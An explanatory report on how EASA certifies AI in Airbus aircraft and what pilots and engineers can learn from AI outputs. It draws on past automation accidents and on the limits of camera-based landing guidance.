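# Transparency of AI Outputs for Pilots and Engineers at Airbus

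## How aircraft are certified and what counts as AI in them

Airbus is developing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that find the runway in camera images, advise flight crews, and help engineers design and maintain aircraft. Such a system is transparent if the people who depend on its output can find out what it does, under what conditions it stops working, and how it reached a result. How much they need to know depends partly on how much harm a failure could cause, which aviation rules have graded for decades, and partly on how much of a decision the system takes over from a person.

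The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies Airbus aircraft and has supplied many of the terms used for AI in them. Its most complete guidance on the subject is a non-binding concept paper, which it has revised since 2021. Issue 02 dates from March 2024, and EASA (2026) released a Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026.

### Programmed automation and learned models

Most of the automation in an airliner is not AI by EASA's definition. An autopilot that holds 35,000 feet follows a control law that engineers wrote. Put simply, the computer subtracts the measured altitude from the selected one, multiplies the difference by fixed factors and uses the result to move the elevators, within limits on pitch and speed. An engineer can find out why the nose went up by tracing the sensor reading to the line of code and the requirement behind it.

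A learned model gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that developers write. One of the use cases in Issue 02 is a visual landing guidance system that EASA studied with the Swiss company Daedalean, in which a neural network takes a camera image and returns the position of the runway. To train the network, developers collect images in which people have marked the runway. A cost function measures the gap between the network's output and the mark, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to shrink that gap over many images. The result is a very large set of weights, and an engineer can't identify any one of them as the rule for runway edges.

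Aviation's software standards assume written rules. The usual one, DO-178C, requires developers to link every requirement to code and every piece of code back to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two standards bodies with a joint committee on machine learning, explain that people can audit a design that people made, but the low-level design produced by training does not trace directly to the functions the aircraft needs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neural networks also break the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. That seems wrong for the systems EASA is considering, because Issue 02 covers only models frozen before approval, and a frozen network on the same hardware will ordinarily give the same output for the same image. However, engineers lack a way to predict from the requirements what the network will output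 for an untested image.

EASA has used three definitions of AI, which differ in the aircraft systems they cover. Its first roadmap, in 2020, covered any technology that appears to emulate human performance, which would include an autopilot. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) used wording from the European Commission's draft AI Act, defining AI as technology that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. An autopilot arguably fits that definition too. The 2023 scheme also had a category for statistical methods such as Bayesian estimation, which includes the Kalman filters in ordinary navigation equipment. The third definition, which Waller presented for the agency in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* in November 2025, requires that the technology infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs, and the statistical category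 has been removed. This definition excludes hand-written control laws but still covers some systems that do not learn, because EASA also counts software that draws its own inferences from a base of logic or knowledge.

Most parts of an AI-based system are conventional. EASA divides such a system into subsystems, at least one of which contains what it calls an AI/ML constituent, which consists of the learned model and the ordinary software that prepares its input and processes its output. In the landing example, the only learned part can be one network, with conventional engineering used for the camera, the image correction, the check that the computed position is plausible, and the cockpit display.

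### The type certificate

A type certificate is a regulator's formal finding that an aircraft design, such as the A350-900, meets the airworthiness requirements. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness from the country that registers it. EASA took over type certification from Europe's national authorities in 2003 and issues Airbus's type certificates. It certified the A350-900 in September 2014. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued its own type certificate that November, because a foreign approval does not automatically apply in the United States.

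Airbus, as the applicant, proposes how it will show compliance with each requirement, runs the analyses and tests, and submits the evidence. EASA agrees to the method and examines the evidence selectively, focusing more on what is new or critical. Most of the requirements for large aeroplanes are in a document called CS-25. If a design has a new feature that CS-25 does not cover, EASA can write a special condition for that project. By 2023, EASA was already applying its AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions.

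After certification, Airbus must still collect reports of failures in service and correct any unsafe design, and EASA can make the correction compulsory through an airworthiness directive. The airline trains its crews, maintains its aircraft and follows approved procedures, usually under the supervision of its national authority. An AI function built into the cockpit therefore falls under the type certificate or an approved change to it, while software that an airline buys to predict pump failures falls under the airline's maintenance arrangements.

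### Failure severity and design assurance

CS-25 requires more severe failures to be less likely. Engineers first list the ways each function could go wrong, called failure conditions, and classify each by its effect. EASA's guidance on the requirement, AMC 25.1309, gives the probability targets, and the industry standard ARP4754 ties the classes to design assurance levels (DALs), which run from A to E.

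| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10,000,000 (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
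| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | None on safety | No target | E |

The figure of one in a billion has a fairly rough origin. Historical records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems to blame for a tenth of them. The regulators assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has around a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, and shared the allowance out equally:

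(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

Nobody can test for that directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate the figure from component failure rates and from how the components back one another up. Under CS-25, there is also a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely the failure.

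Aviation's quantitative safety thresholds apply to failure conditions. Under existing practice, as EASA explains in Issue 02, only hardware fails at random, and engineers do not assign a failure rate to software. They assume instead that a sufficiently disciplined development process has reduced the risk of a harmful error to an acceptable level. The more severe the failure condition, the more disciplined the process must be. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is therefore only partly right when it cites aviation as proof that regulators can set quantitative safety thresholds for highly complex systems, with DO-178 as the cornerstone.

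DO-178C lists 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. The stricter levels also require more thorough tests. Level C tests must run every statement in the code. At level A, testers must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a warning sounds when the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up, they need cases in which changing only the height turns the warning on or off, and cases in which changing only the gear does. Engineers can learn little about a neural network from these measures, because processing a single image can run nearly all of its code while testing almost none of what it learned.

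EASA has responded by keeping learned models out of the highest levels. In Issue 02 it said it would at first accept supervised models, which are trained on labelled examples, only where no item in the AI/ML constituent has level A or B. For models trained on unlabelled data, the highest level it would accept was D. Designers can ordinarily give an item a lower level if an independent item backs it up, but EASA ruled this out inside an AI/ML constituent. Proposed Issue 03 would loosen this a little, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of its opening chapters. An applicant who shows that an AI function makes operations safer overall could be allowed to lower the level by one, though never for the most catastrophic conditions, and an EASA board would judge each case.

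### EASA's AI levels

EASA also grades an AI-based system by how it divides decisions with the end user, the person who works with its output. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) describes four broad levels, 0 to 3, and the blog summary gives the sublevels of Proposed Issue 03. The examples below for Levels 1B to 3A come from EASA's Issue 02. The Level 1A example comes from *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), which presents HaGen, a tool that uses a large language model and past incident reports to draft hazard scenarios for safety analysts. The examples for Levels 0 and 3B are simple illustrations.

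| AI level | What the system does | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | People, with no direct contact with the system | Sorting of sensor data that no crew member sees |
| 1A: augmentation | Organises, combines or predicts information for the end user | End user | HaGen drafts hazard scenarios and an analyst reviews each one |
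| 1B: assistance | Helps the end user choose between options | End user | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot confirms or amends |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out actions, and may select them, under a fixed division of tasks | End user or system; the end user can check and override every decision | Automatic continuation of a landing at decision height, which the pilot can break off |
| 2B: collaboration | Works towards a shared goal, with tasks that can change hands in real time | Shared; the end user can intervene in every action | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
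| 3A: safeguarded automation | Selects and carries out actions with full authority | System; a person can step in after an alert | A fleet of drones whose supervisor can end one flight after an alert |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | The same, with no end user involved | System | A drone flight that nobody supervises |

Level 2A is the first level at which the system can make some decisions instead of the human. Up to Level 1B, the end user makes every choice, even if the system has narrowed the options. Some 2A systems only carry out what the pilot has chosen, such as setting up the aircraft for the approach, but others select the action themselves while the pilot watches. The blog treats the step from Level 2 to Level 3 as more important, because that is where the person can no longer intervene in everything.

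Issue 02 is slightly inconsistent about the border between Levels 1 and 2. In its overview, EASA has the end user carry out all actions at Level 1, but in a later note it allows some automatic action at that level and calls this irrelevant to the classification. The note fits the rest of the scheme better, since authority over the decision separates 1B from 2A. The border between 1A and 1B is less clear. HaGen's developers justify its Level 1A classification by pointing out that an expert reviews every output, but a person also makes the final decision at 1B. The tool would move up to 1B if it helped users choose between courses of action.

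The level is also fixed for the whole system, unlike an autopilot's mode, which can change several times in one flight. An AI-based system takes the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and an applicant unsure between two levels has to assume the higher one. Systems without a learned model got no level under Issue 02. That includes today's autopilots, although they act by themselves under a pilot who can override them, which looks a good deal like 2A.

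A failure can be severe even when the AI level is low. Software that marks possible cracks in X-ray images of a wing part might be Level 1A because an inspector makes every decision, but a crack that both miss could still destroy the aircraft. EASA therefore considers severity and AI level separately when deciding how much evidence to ask for.

Issue 02's scale began at Level 1A, and Level 0 has since been added. EASA's 2026 paper calls Level 0 "non-decisional information automation", while the blog summary calls it "low automation". Issue 02 used the term "human-AI teaming" for both Levels 2A and 2B, but according to the blog, the newer text uses it only for 2B. EASA defined Level 3 in 2024 but gave no guidance for it. Proposed Issue 03 adds some, including the idea that an independent oversight system might take over monitoring from a person. It also extends the guidance to reinforcement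 learning (learning by trial, error and reward) and knowledge-based AI.

### Who needs to know what

EASA describes transparency as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The term covers at least three different deliverables, and a system can supply one without the others.

Pilots and engineers need information they can use during the task. A pilot using a camera-based landing aid on final approach has seconds, and wants to know whether the runway position on the display is usable now. A maintenance engineer dealing with a predicted pump failure has perhaps an hour, and may want to see the readings behind the prediction. EASA calls this operational explainability, meaning understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produced its result, provided at a level of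 detail and a time that suit the end user. A map of the network's internal activity might help its developers, but it would not meet that standard in the cockpit.

A certifier examines the model before it enters service and wants evidence about all of its behaviour. This includes evidence of whether the training images represent the operational design domain (the conditions the component was designed for), where in that domain the network performs badly, and why. Development explainability, the technical account of how the model works, helps explain the poor performance. Most of the remaining evidence comes from learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the data and the training.

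EASA groups accident investigators with developers and certifiers because all of them want a detailed view of the inner workings. But a certifier who doubts a result can ask Airbus for another test, while an investigator starts from a single event and has only the data the aircraft stored. EASA therefore asks for data recording, both for investigations and for continuous monitoring in service. For the landing aid, a useful record would include the camera input, the network's output, the software version and what the display showed at that moment. Without the display data, nobody could tell afterwards whether the system gave a wrong runway position or the crew misread a correct one.

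## What Airbus crews are told by today's automation

Airbus pilots already work with computers whose internal processes they can't see. They learn what the automation is doing mainly from a mode display and a central alerting system, and their authority over the aircraft depends on which set of flight control rules is active. This equipment contains no learned models, but it has a long accident record, from which investigators have worked out what the computers calculated and what the pilots could have known about it.

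### The mode display and ECAM

Each pilot has a primary flight display, which shows the aircraft's attitude, speed, altitude and vertical speed. It can also show the flight director, a pair of bars that the pilot follows when flying by hand. The flight mode annunciator, a strip across the top of the display, shows short codes for what the autopilot and automatic thrust are doing. For example, "V/S −800" means the autopilot is holding a descent of 800 feet per minute. Other codes show modes that will take over once some condition is met. To change the descent, a pilot sets a target on the flight control unit, a panel below the windscreen, then checks the strip to confirm that the autopilot has accepted it. The strip doesn't show why a mode changed, so a pilot who sees an unexpected change has to work out the cause from training.

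The electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM) alerts crews to faults and shows the procedures for dealing with them. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on Qantas flight 72, describes how the A330's version works.

| ECAM level | What it means for the crew | Sound | A330 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (red) | Act immediately | Repeating chime, special sound or synthetic voice | Autopilot disconnection |
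| 2 (amber) | Know about it, and deal with it when time allows | Single chime | Fault in an inertial reference unit |
| 1 (amber) | Monitor the situation, because a backup has gone or a system has degraded | None | Pitch fault in one flight control computer |

Below each message, ECAM lists any required actions in blue, and each action disappears once the crew has completed it. The screen has seven lines for messages. More serious alerts appear at the top, and alerts of the same level are listed newest first. The display shows pilots what to do about a fault with little explanation of how it arose, which is usually what a busy crew needs. A few emergencies have no ECAM procedure. One is unreliable airspeed, for which pilots must carry out the procedure from memory.

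ECAM also depends on the fault being detected. Most A330 systems test themselves and mark their own output as valid or invalid. If a unit fails and its self-test doesn't detect the failure, it can keep sending wrong data marked as valid, and ECAM may show no message.

### Flight control laws

On a fly-by-wire Airbus, the sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. The rules that turn the signals into movement are called control laws, and they have three levels.

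In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within a set range of speed, attitude, load and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle of attack gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the largest angle of attack that the computers allow. The computers also keep the pilot from rolling past a bank of about 67 degrees.

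After certain failures, the computers switch to alternate law, which lacks some of these protections, including the one against stalling. With further failures, they switch to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick and there are no protections. ECAM indicates the change to alternate law, and amber crosses should appear on the primary flight displays.

In normal law, an Airbus pilot has the final say only within the limits enforced by the flight control protections, although pilots are often described as always having it. Disconnecting the autopilot doesn't remove the protections, which also run when a pilot flies by hand. To remove them, the crew would have to switch off computers or the units that feed them data. There is a good case for this design, because a startled pilot can stall or overstress an aircraft in seconds, but the protections work reliably only if the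 data they use is accurate.

### Air Inter 148: a rate that looked like an angle

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 descending towards Strasbourg at night flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The crew had changed their approach plan late, and their workload rose suddenly as they lined up with the runway.

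The autopilot flew a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when the approach called for about 800. The investigators never established why with certainty. In the chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), they thought it "quite probable" that the crew had confused two descent modes or entered the wrong number. One knob on the flight control unit set either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. In the window above the knob, "−3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees and "−33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. An aircraft with a ground speed of 140 knots covers about 14,200 feet per minute, so an angle of 3.3 degrees would have given

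14,200 × tan 3.3° ≈ 820 feet per minute,

which is very close to the intended descent.

The pilots' displays showed evidence of the mistake in the high vertical speed, the nose-down attitude and the rising airspeed. The Commission criticised the crew for poor cross-checking and missed callouts, but it also found that the display of vertical information, though suitable for normal flight, did too little to alert a crew to an error. The primary flight display did not show the target that the autopilot was following. The navigation screen had a detailed map but no side view of the descent or the high ground below it, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

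The French aviation authority warned operators about the two modes within a month, as the Commission noted in its *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993). The Commission asked in its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) for the target to appear on the primary flight display and for the control panel to show it in unambiguous units. Airbus later gave the vertical speed window four digits. More broadly, the Commission complained that pilots of the new generation of airliners had to look straight at small codes and decode them to know what the autopilot was doing. A crew who only glanced at the codes could misread them, so accurate information on the screen was not enough. The Commission also asked regulators to revise the certification rules for flight-deck design.

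### Air France 447: a warning that stopped during the stall

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Because the airspeed readings were inconsistent, the computers disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust and switched to alternate law, so the aircraft no longer had stall protection.

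The crew understood part of this quickly. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot who was not flying said they had lost the speeds, then mentioned alternate law. He went on to read out ECAM messages in a disorganised way, but these were about consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The procedure the pilots needed was one of the few they had to remember, and the BEA found that they never connected the lost speeds with it. Meanwhile the other pilot had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and slowed.

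The flight director may have made this worse. Its bars disappeared without the crew switching them off, and reappeared at times later. The flight recorder didn't store their position, so the investigators had to reconstruct it, as AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) explained. "Slavishly" in that title is too strong, because a reconstruction can show that the bars would have indicated a nose-up input, but not that the pilot was looking at them. He also couldn't tell from the bars whether the data behind them was reliable.

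The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the pilot mostly kept pulling back. It stopped when the measured speeds became so low that the computers treated them as invalid. By then the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the stall was much deeper. About half a minute later, the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, which made the speeds valid again and brought the warning back. A pilot who didn't know about the cut-off could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The crew could not check this against the angle of attack, because the A330, like most airliners, did not display it to pilots.

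However, the cut-off, which Aviation Safety magazine gave as 60 knots, can't explain why the crew failed to respond to the first 54 seconds of a correct warning. The BEA stressed training as well as design, and its director said the same thing could have happened to another crew, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*. The BEA also recommended an announcement whenever the flight director disengages or re-engages, and a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. The A330's speed probes were upgraded only after the accident, despite earlier incidents.

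### Qantas 72: false data marked as valid

The protections themselves caused the upset on Qantas flight 72. On 7 October 2008, the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet toward Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending short bursts of wrong values. These units supply speed, altitude and angle of attack to the displays and the flight control computers. Two minutes later, the aircraft pitched down hard enough to throw people against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

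The computers were supposed to be able to handle a faulty unit. They processed the angle of attack roughly as follows:

1. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared all three sensors for consistency.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 moved too far from the middle value of the three, they held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a sensor stayed too far from the middle value for more than one second, they rejected its air data source for the rest of the flight.
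4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without first checking it against sensor 3.

A spike shorter than one second started the hold without causing a rejection. If another spike was present exactly when the hold ended, it went straight into the calculation. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with a true angle of 2.3 degrees and a false one of 50.6:

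(50.6° + 2.3°) ÷ 2 ≈ 26°.

An A330 in cruise normally has an angle of attack of 2 or 3 degrees, so the computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall. One protection added 4 degrees of nose-down elevator and another function added 6. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds.

Before the dive, the pilots saw the autopilot disconnect, the captain's speed and altitude readings fluctuate, and ECAM cautions arrive one after another. They also heard warnings for flying too slowly and too fast. ECAM showed a fault in the inertial half of the unit but not in the air data half, which was still marking its false values as valid. Switching off the air data half would have prevented the dive. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect a crew to work that out in two minutes, especially since nothing suggested a danger to the flight controls.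 After the dive, the messages changed too often for the crew to deal with them, and the pilots called the airline's engineers by satellite phone. Because the automatic trim had stopped working, they also thought the aircraft was in direct law, but it was in alternate law.

Airbus issued a new procedure eight days later. If the inertial half of a unit failed, the crew were to switch off the air data half too. In December 2008, the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330, and its crew switched off the air data half after 28 seconds. The aircraft did not dive, but the procedure may not be the reason, because a 2006 flight had the same fault for about 30 minutes with no reported effect on its flight path. The crew's response does show that pilots can act quickly on a short instruction without understanding the algorithm. Airbus also rewrote the algorithm and removed the 1.2-second hold.

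The ATSB classified the event as hazardous. It was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The design therefore met the certification limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, even though it left this crew with almost no way to find out what was wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of disclosure

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also pushed the nose down because of a false angle of attack. It moved the 737 MAX's horizontal stabiliser using data from one sensor, and could do so repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew of Lion Air 610, which crashed in October 2018, were trying to counter a function they had never heard of. Airbus crews do learn about the angle-of-attack protection in training. The Qantas crew didn't know about a flaw that Airbus hadn't found either.

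*Safe Skies, Clear Logic*, a slide deck by Halawi, Miller and Holley (2026), cites the 737 MAX as evidence that transparency alone is insufficient, but gives no argument for this. The Lion Air accident mostly suggests that transparency was missing. The crash of Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019 is better evidence, because Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by then. The crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but couldn't turn the trim wheel by hand at that speed. After they restored the power, MCAS activated again. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing then changed MCAS itself so that it compares two sensors and activates only once for each high reading.

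None of these accidents involved a learned model, so they don't show how often such a model would fail, but they are relevant to what a crew could do if it did. If a landing aid's network gives a wrong runway position and the system marks it as valid, the pilots are in much the same situation as the Qantas crew. Fixing the fault is harder with AI, though. Airbus could trace the Qantas dive to a particular step in a written algorithm and remove it, but with a neural network, engineers may be able to reproduce the wrong output without finding any single step to correct.

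### CS 25.1302 and what it requires

EASA's main rule on how flight-deck equipment must work for its users is CS 25.1302, which it added to CS-25 in 2007, after the A320 and A330 were designed. The rule covers equipment that pilots operate from their seats. The applicant must show that trained crews can use this equipment safely, both by itself and together with everything else on the flight deck. Its guidance, AMC 25.1302, covers four main subjects. The last column shows how they apply, in hindsight, to the Airbus accidents.

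| Subject | What the design must provide | Where an older design fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Controls that suit the task and that pilots can use without ambiguity | Air Inter 148: one knob set either a rate or an angle |
| Presentation of information | Clear information, available in time for the task | Qantas 72: no air data fault message before the dives |
| System behaviour | Predictable behaviour that lets the crew intervene | Air France 447: the stall warning returned when the nose went down |
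| Management of crew error | Help in detecting and recovering from errors that designers can reasonably expect | Air Inter 148: the target was missing from the primary flight display |

The rule assumes that the crew act in good faith, and its section on errors does not cover skill-related mistakes in manual flying. Applicants can sometimes show compliance by similarity to an approved design, but for more novel or complex designs EASA expects stronger evidence, such as trials with pilots in a simulator or in flight. Pilots are expected to understand the system behaviour that affects their work, such as when a stall warning will sound, but not the code that triggers it.

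This approach works best when the designers know how the equipment behaves. A trial with pilots might well have exposed the confusing window on the A320's control panel, but probably not the Qantas fault, because nobody knew to simulate two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

EASA considers the existing human factors requirements sufficient for Level 1A AI. These systems only present information, so certifiers can assess them much like any other display. Level 1B systems make recommendations, which can be bad even when clearly displayed, so the pilot needs some basis for judging them. Level 2 systems also make decisions and take actions themselves. EASA says its guidance has to address new problems, including the limits of human understanding of learned models and the sharing of authority between people and AI. Issue 02 therefore supplements the existing requirements with objectives on operational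 explainability, human-AI teaming, new kinds of interface, and error and failure handling.

The line between 1A and 1B is convenient for certification, but it may be too lenient on Level 1A systems. The captain's display on Qantas 72 presented information without recommending anything, and he still had to compare it with two other sets of instruments before he could tell that it was wrong. A pilot given a predicted value from a learned model may have no second instrument to compare it with.

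## Airbus's camera-based landing and taxi assistance

Airbus is developing systems that use cameras and neural networks to locate an aircraft during landing and taxiing. Crews could compare the systems' output with their existing position data, but they would also have one more output to judge. Airbus has tried the technology on A350 test aircraft and on a truck with an A350 cockpit, but no Airbus airliner has a certified function that uses a learned model to land or taxi. Airbus's *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) describes the company's latest landing system as "far from commercial certification".

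### Why Airbus wants another position source

Airliners have landed automatically for decades, usually with an instrument landing system (ILS). Antennas near the runway transmit one radio beam that marks the centreline and another that marks the descent path, usually at 3 degrees. A receiver on the aircraft measures the deviation from each beam, and the autopilot steers to reduce it. In the last seconds, the autopilot gets the aircraft's height from a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground. An ILS works in thick fog, but the airport has to buy and maintain the antennas, and each landing direction needs its own set. A newer alternative, the ground-based augmentation system, corrects satellite navigation signals, so it needs both satellites and a ground station.

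Airbus wants an onboard position source that depends on neither ground equipment nor satellite navigation. Aircraft could then land automatically at airports that lack the ground equipment, and crews would have a backup when satellite navigation fails. Satellite signals are weak, so a jammer on the ground can overpower them. Spoofing, in which someone transmits false signals, can be harder to notice because the receiver may calculate a wrong position and mark it as valid.

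Automatic landing at airports without an instrument landing system (ILS) may matter less to airlines than it sounds. According to *Vision-Based Aircraft Functions for Autonomous Flight Systems* (Stoschek, 2025), a slide deck from Airbus's Silicon Valley innovation centre Acubed, 90% of aircraft operate at fewer than 10% of airports. Most busy airports already have an ILS. Using cameras to check satellite navigation would be useful on more flights, although an ILS would still work if satellite signals were jammed.

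The need is clearer on taxiways, where an ILS gives no guidance. Jonathan Rigaud, who led Airbus's Optimate taxi project, told FlightGlobal in 2025 that GPS did not provide enough "robustness and integrity" for locating an aircraft on the ground. Integrity here means users can trust the position or get a warning when they can't.

### From the camera to the cockpit

Airbus's announcements describe what its landing systems are for, but not the processing in detail. A typical camera-based system works roughly like this:

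1. A forward-facing camera takes an image, and conventional software corrects the distortion from the lens.
2. A neural network finds the runway and gives the pixel positions of its corners.
3. Conventional software looks up the runway's real dimensions and location in a database. It then calculates where the camera must be for the corners to appear at those pixels.
4. The software compares this position with the ones from satellite navigation, inertial sensors and any ILS.
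5. Guidance software works out how far the aircraft is from the intended path and how to correct it.
6. The correction goes to the flight director, for the pilot to follow, or straight to the autopilot. If the position sources disagree, the crew gets an alert.

An error by the network in step 2 affects the guidance unless the comparison in step 4 detects it. With two sources, the software can detect a disagreement but can't identify which source is wrong. A third source can make that possible if engineers design the comparison correctly. On Qantas 72, the A330's computers had three angle-of-attack sensors and still used a false value from one.

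The comparison is weakest where a camera would be most useful. At a remote airport with no ILS, during satellite jamming, the main remaining check on horizontal position is the inertial system. It tracks position by adding up measured acceleration and rotation from a known starting point, so small errors accumulate and can reach a kilometre or more in an hour. The system is still accurate enough to reject a runway at the wrong airport, but not to confirm that the aircraft is over the centreline. The radio altimeter can check only height, not sideways position.

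The position calculated from camera images also has to be independent of the sources it checks. Airbus describes its latest system, the Vision Landing Application, as an "additional and independent positioning source". However, an Airbus interviewee in Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *Airbus's edge AI vision could land jets without assistance, says R&D leader* described computer vision as combining cameras with satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Combining sources usually gives a better estimate, but if the "camera" position uses satellite data, spoofed satellite signals could corrupt both that position and the satellite position it is meant to check. Engineers can avoid this by calculating one position from the camera alone and a second from all the sensors. It is unclear from Airbus's descriptions which arrangement it uses.

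Processing time also matters because an aircraft at 140 knots moves about 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so a late result describes a position the aircraft has already left. Airbus says it is aiming for "time-deterministic" computer vision, meaning that each result must arrive within a fixed time.

### How a pixel error becomes a position error

A simple example shows how accurate the network has to be. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe an Airbus camera. Suppose the image is 2,000 pixels wide and covers an angle of about 37 degrees. The camera's focal length, expressed in pixels, is then about 3,000, and an object's width in the image is

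width in pixels = 3,000 × real width ÷ distance.

A runway 45 metres wide whose near end is 3,000 metres away therefore appears 45 pixels wide. The software reverses the formula to get the distance:

distance = 3,000 × 45 ÷ 45 = 3,000 metres.

If the network puts the two edges one pixel too close together, the software calculates

3,000 × 45 ÷ 44 ≈ 3,068 metres,

and the estimated position is 68 metres too far back. A sideways shift of the whole runway by one pixel has a much smaller effect. It moves the estimated position by the distance divided by 3,000, or 1 metre.

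| Distance to the runway | Runway width in the image | Distance error from one pixel of width | Sideways error from one pixel of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 22.5 pixels | about 270 m | 2 m |
| 3,000 m | 45 pixels | about 67 m | 1 m |
| 1,000 m | 135 pixels | about 7 m | 0.3 m |
| 500 m | 270 pixels | about 2 m | 0.2 m |

Each time the distance to the runway halves, the distance error falls to a quarter and the sideways error to half. The large distance errors far from the runway are less serious than their size suggests, because on a 3-degree path the correct height changes by only about 5 metres for every 100 metres of distance. An error of 67 metres therefore shifts the target height by about 3.5 metres.

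The sideways figures assume that the software has the camera's exact heading. If the heading is wrong by 0.1 degrees, the position at 3,000 metres is wrong by about 5 metres, more than a one-pixel error causes. The software can reduce this problem by measuring how much the runway appears to lean when seen from the left or right of the centreline. A heading error barely changes the lean because it moves both ends of the runway by the same amount. For a 3,000-metre runway seen from 3,000 metres away, each metre off the centreline separates the two ends sideways by half a pixel, so a one-pixel error in the lean causes a position error of 2 metres.

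All of this depends on the database having the correct runway. A runway 30 metres wide appears 30 pixels wide from 3,000 metres away. Software that assumes it is 45 metres wide would calculate from the same image that the aircraft is 4,500 metres away and 50% higher than it really is. Pilots are prone to a similar illusion when approaching narrow runways and can descend too low as a result.

### Where cameras fail

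Fog is the most serious limitation, because crews most need automatic landing today in poor visibility. If an ordinary camera can pick out objects only 300 metres ahead, the near end of the runway comes into view about four seconds before the aircraft crosses it. Approach lights would give the system a little longer. A camera could therefore extend automatic landing to more airports in reasonable weather, but it couldn't replace an ILS in dense fog. Infrared cameras help in some conditions, and radar works better than visible light in fog but shows less detail. In Euronews' *Airbus at Vivatech* (2026), Rigaud listed help in heavy rain and fog among Optimate's aims, using radar and lidar as well as cameras. Fog also weakens lidar, because lidar uses light.

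Glare from a low sun ahead of the aircraft may turn a group of pixels completely white, and a wet runway can reflect enough light to hide its painted lines. If the network then finds no runway, the software can at least detect that something is wrong. A misplaced runway corner is more dangerous, because the calculated position still looks normal.

Worn markings can cause that kind of error, as can the rubber that tyres leave over the paint where aircraft touch down. Airports also sometimes move the start of the landing area and leave the old tarmac in place. A network that mistakes the end of the tarmac for the start of the landing area could be wrong by hundreds of metres. Averaging over many images reduces errors that vary randomly between images, but not an error that the runway itself causes in every image.

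An unfamiliar runway may differ from those in the training images in lighting, surroundings or surface colour. The network may also identify the wrong strip of tarmac, because many airports have parallel runways and a taxiway can look like a runway from a distance. The system would then calculate an accurate position relative to the wrong strip. A confidence estimate, or a monitor that detects conditions outside the operational design domain, could warn of some of these failures.

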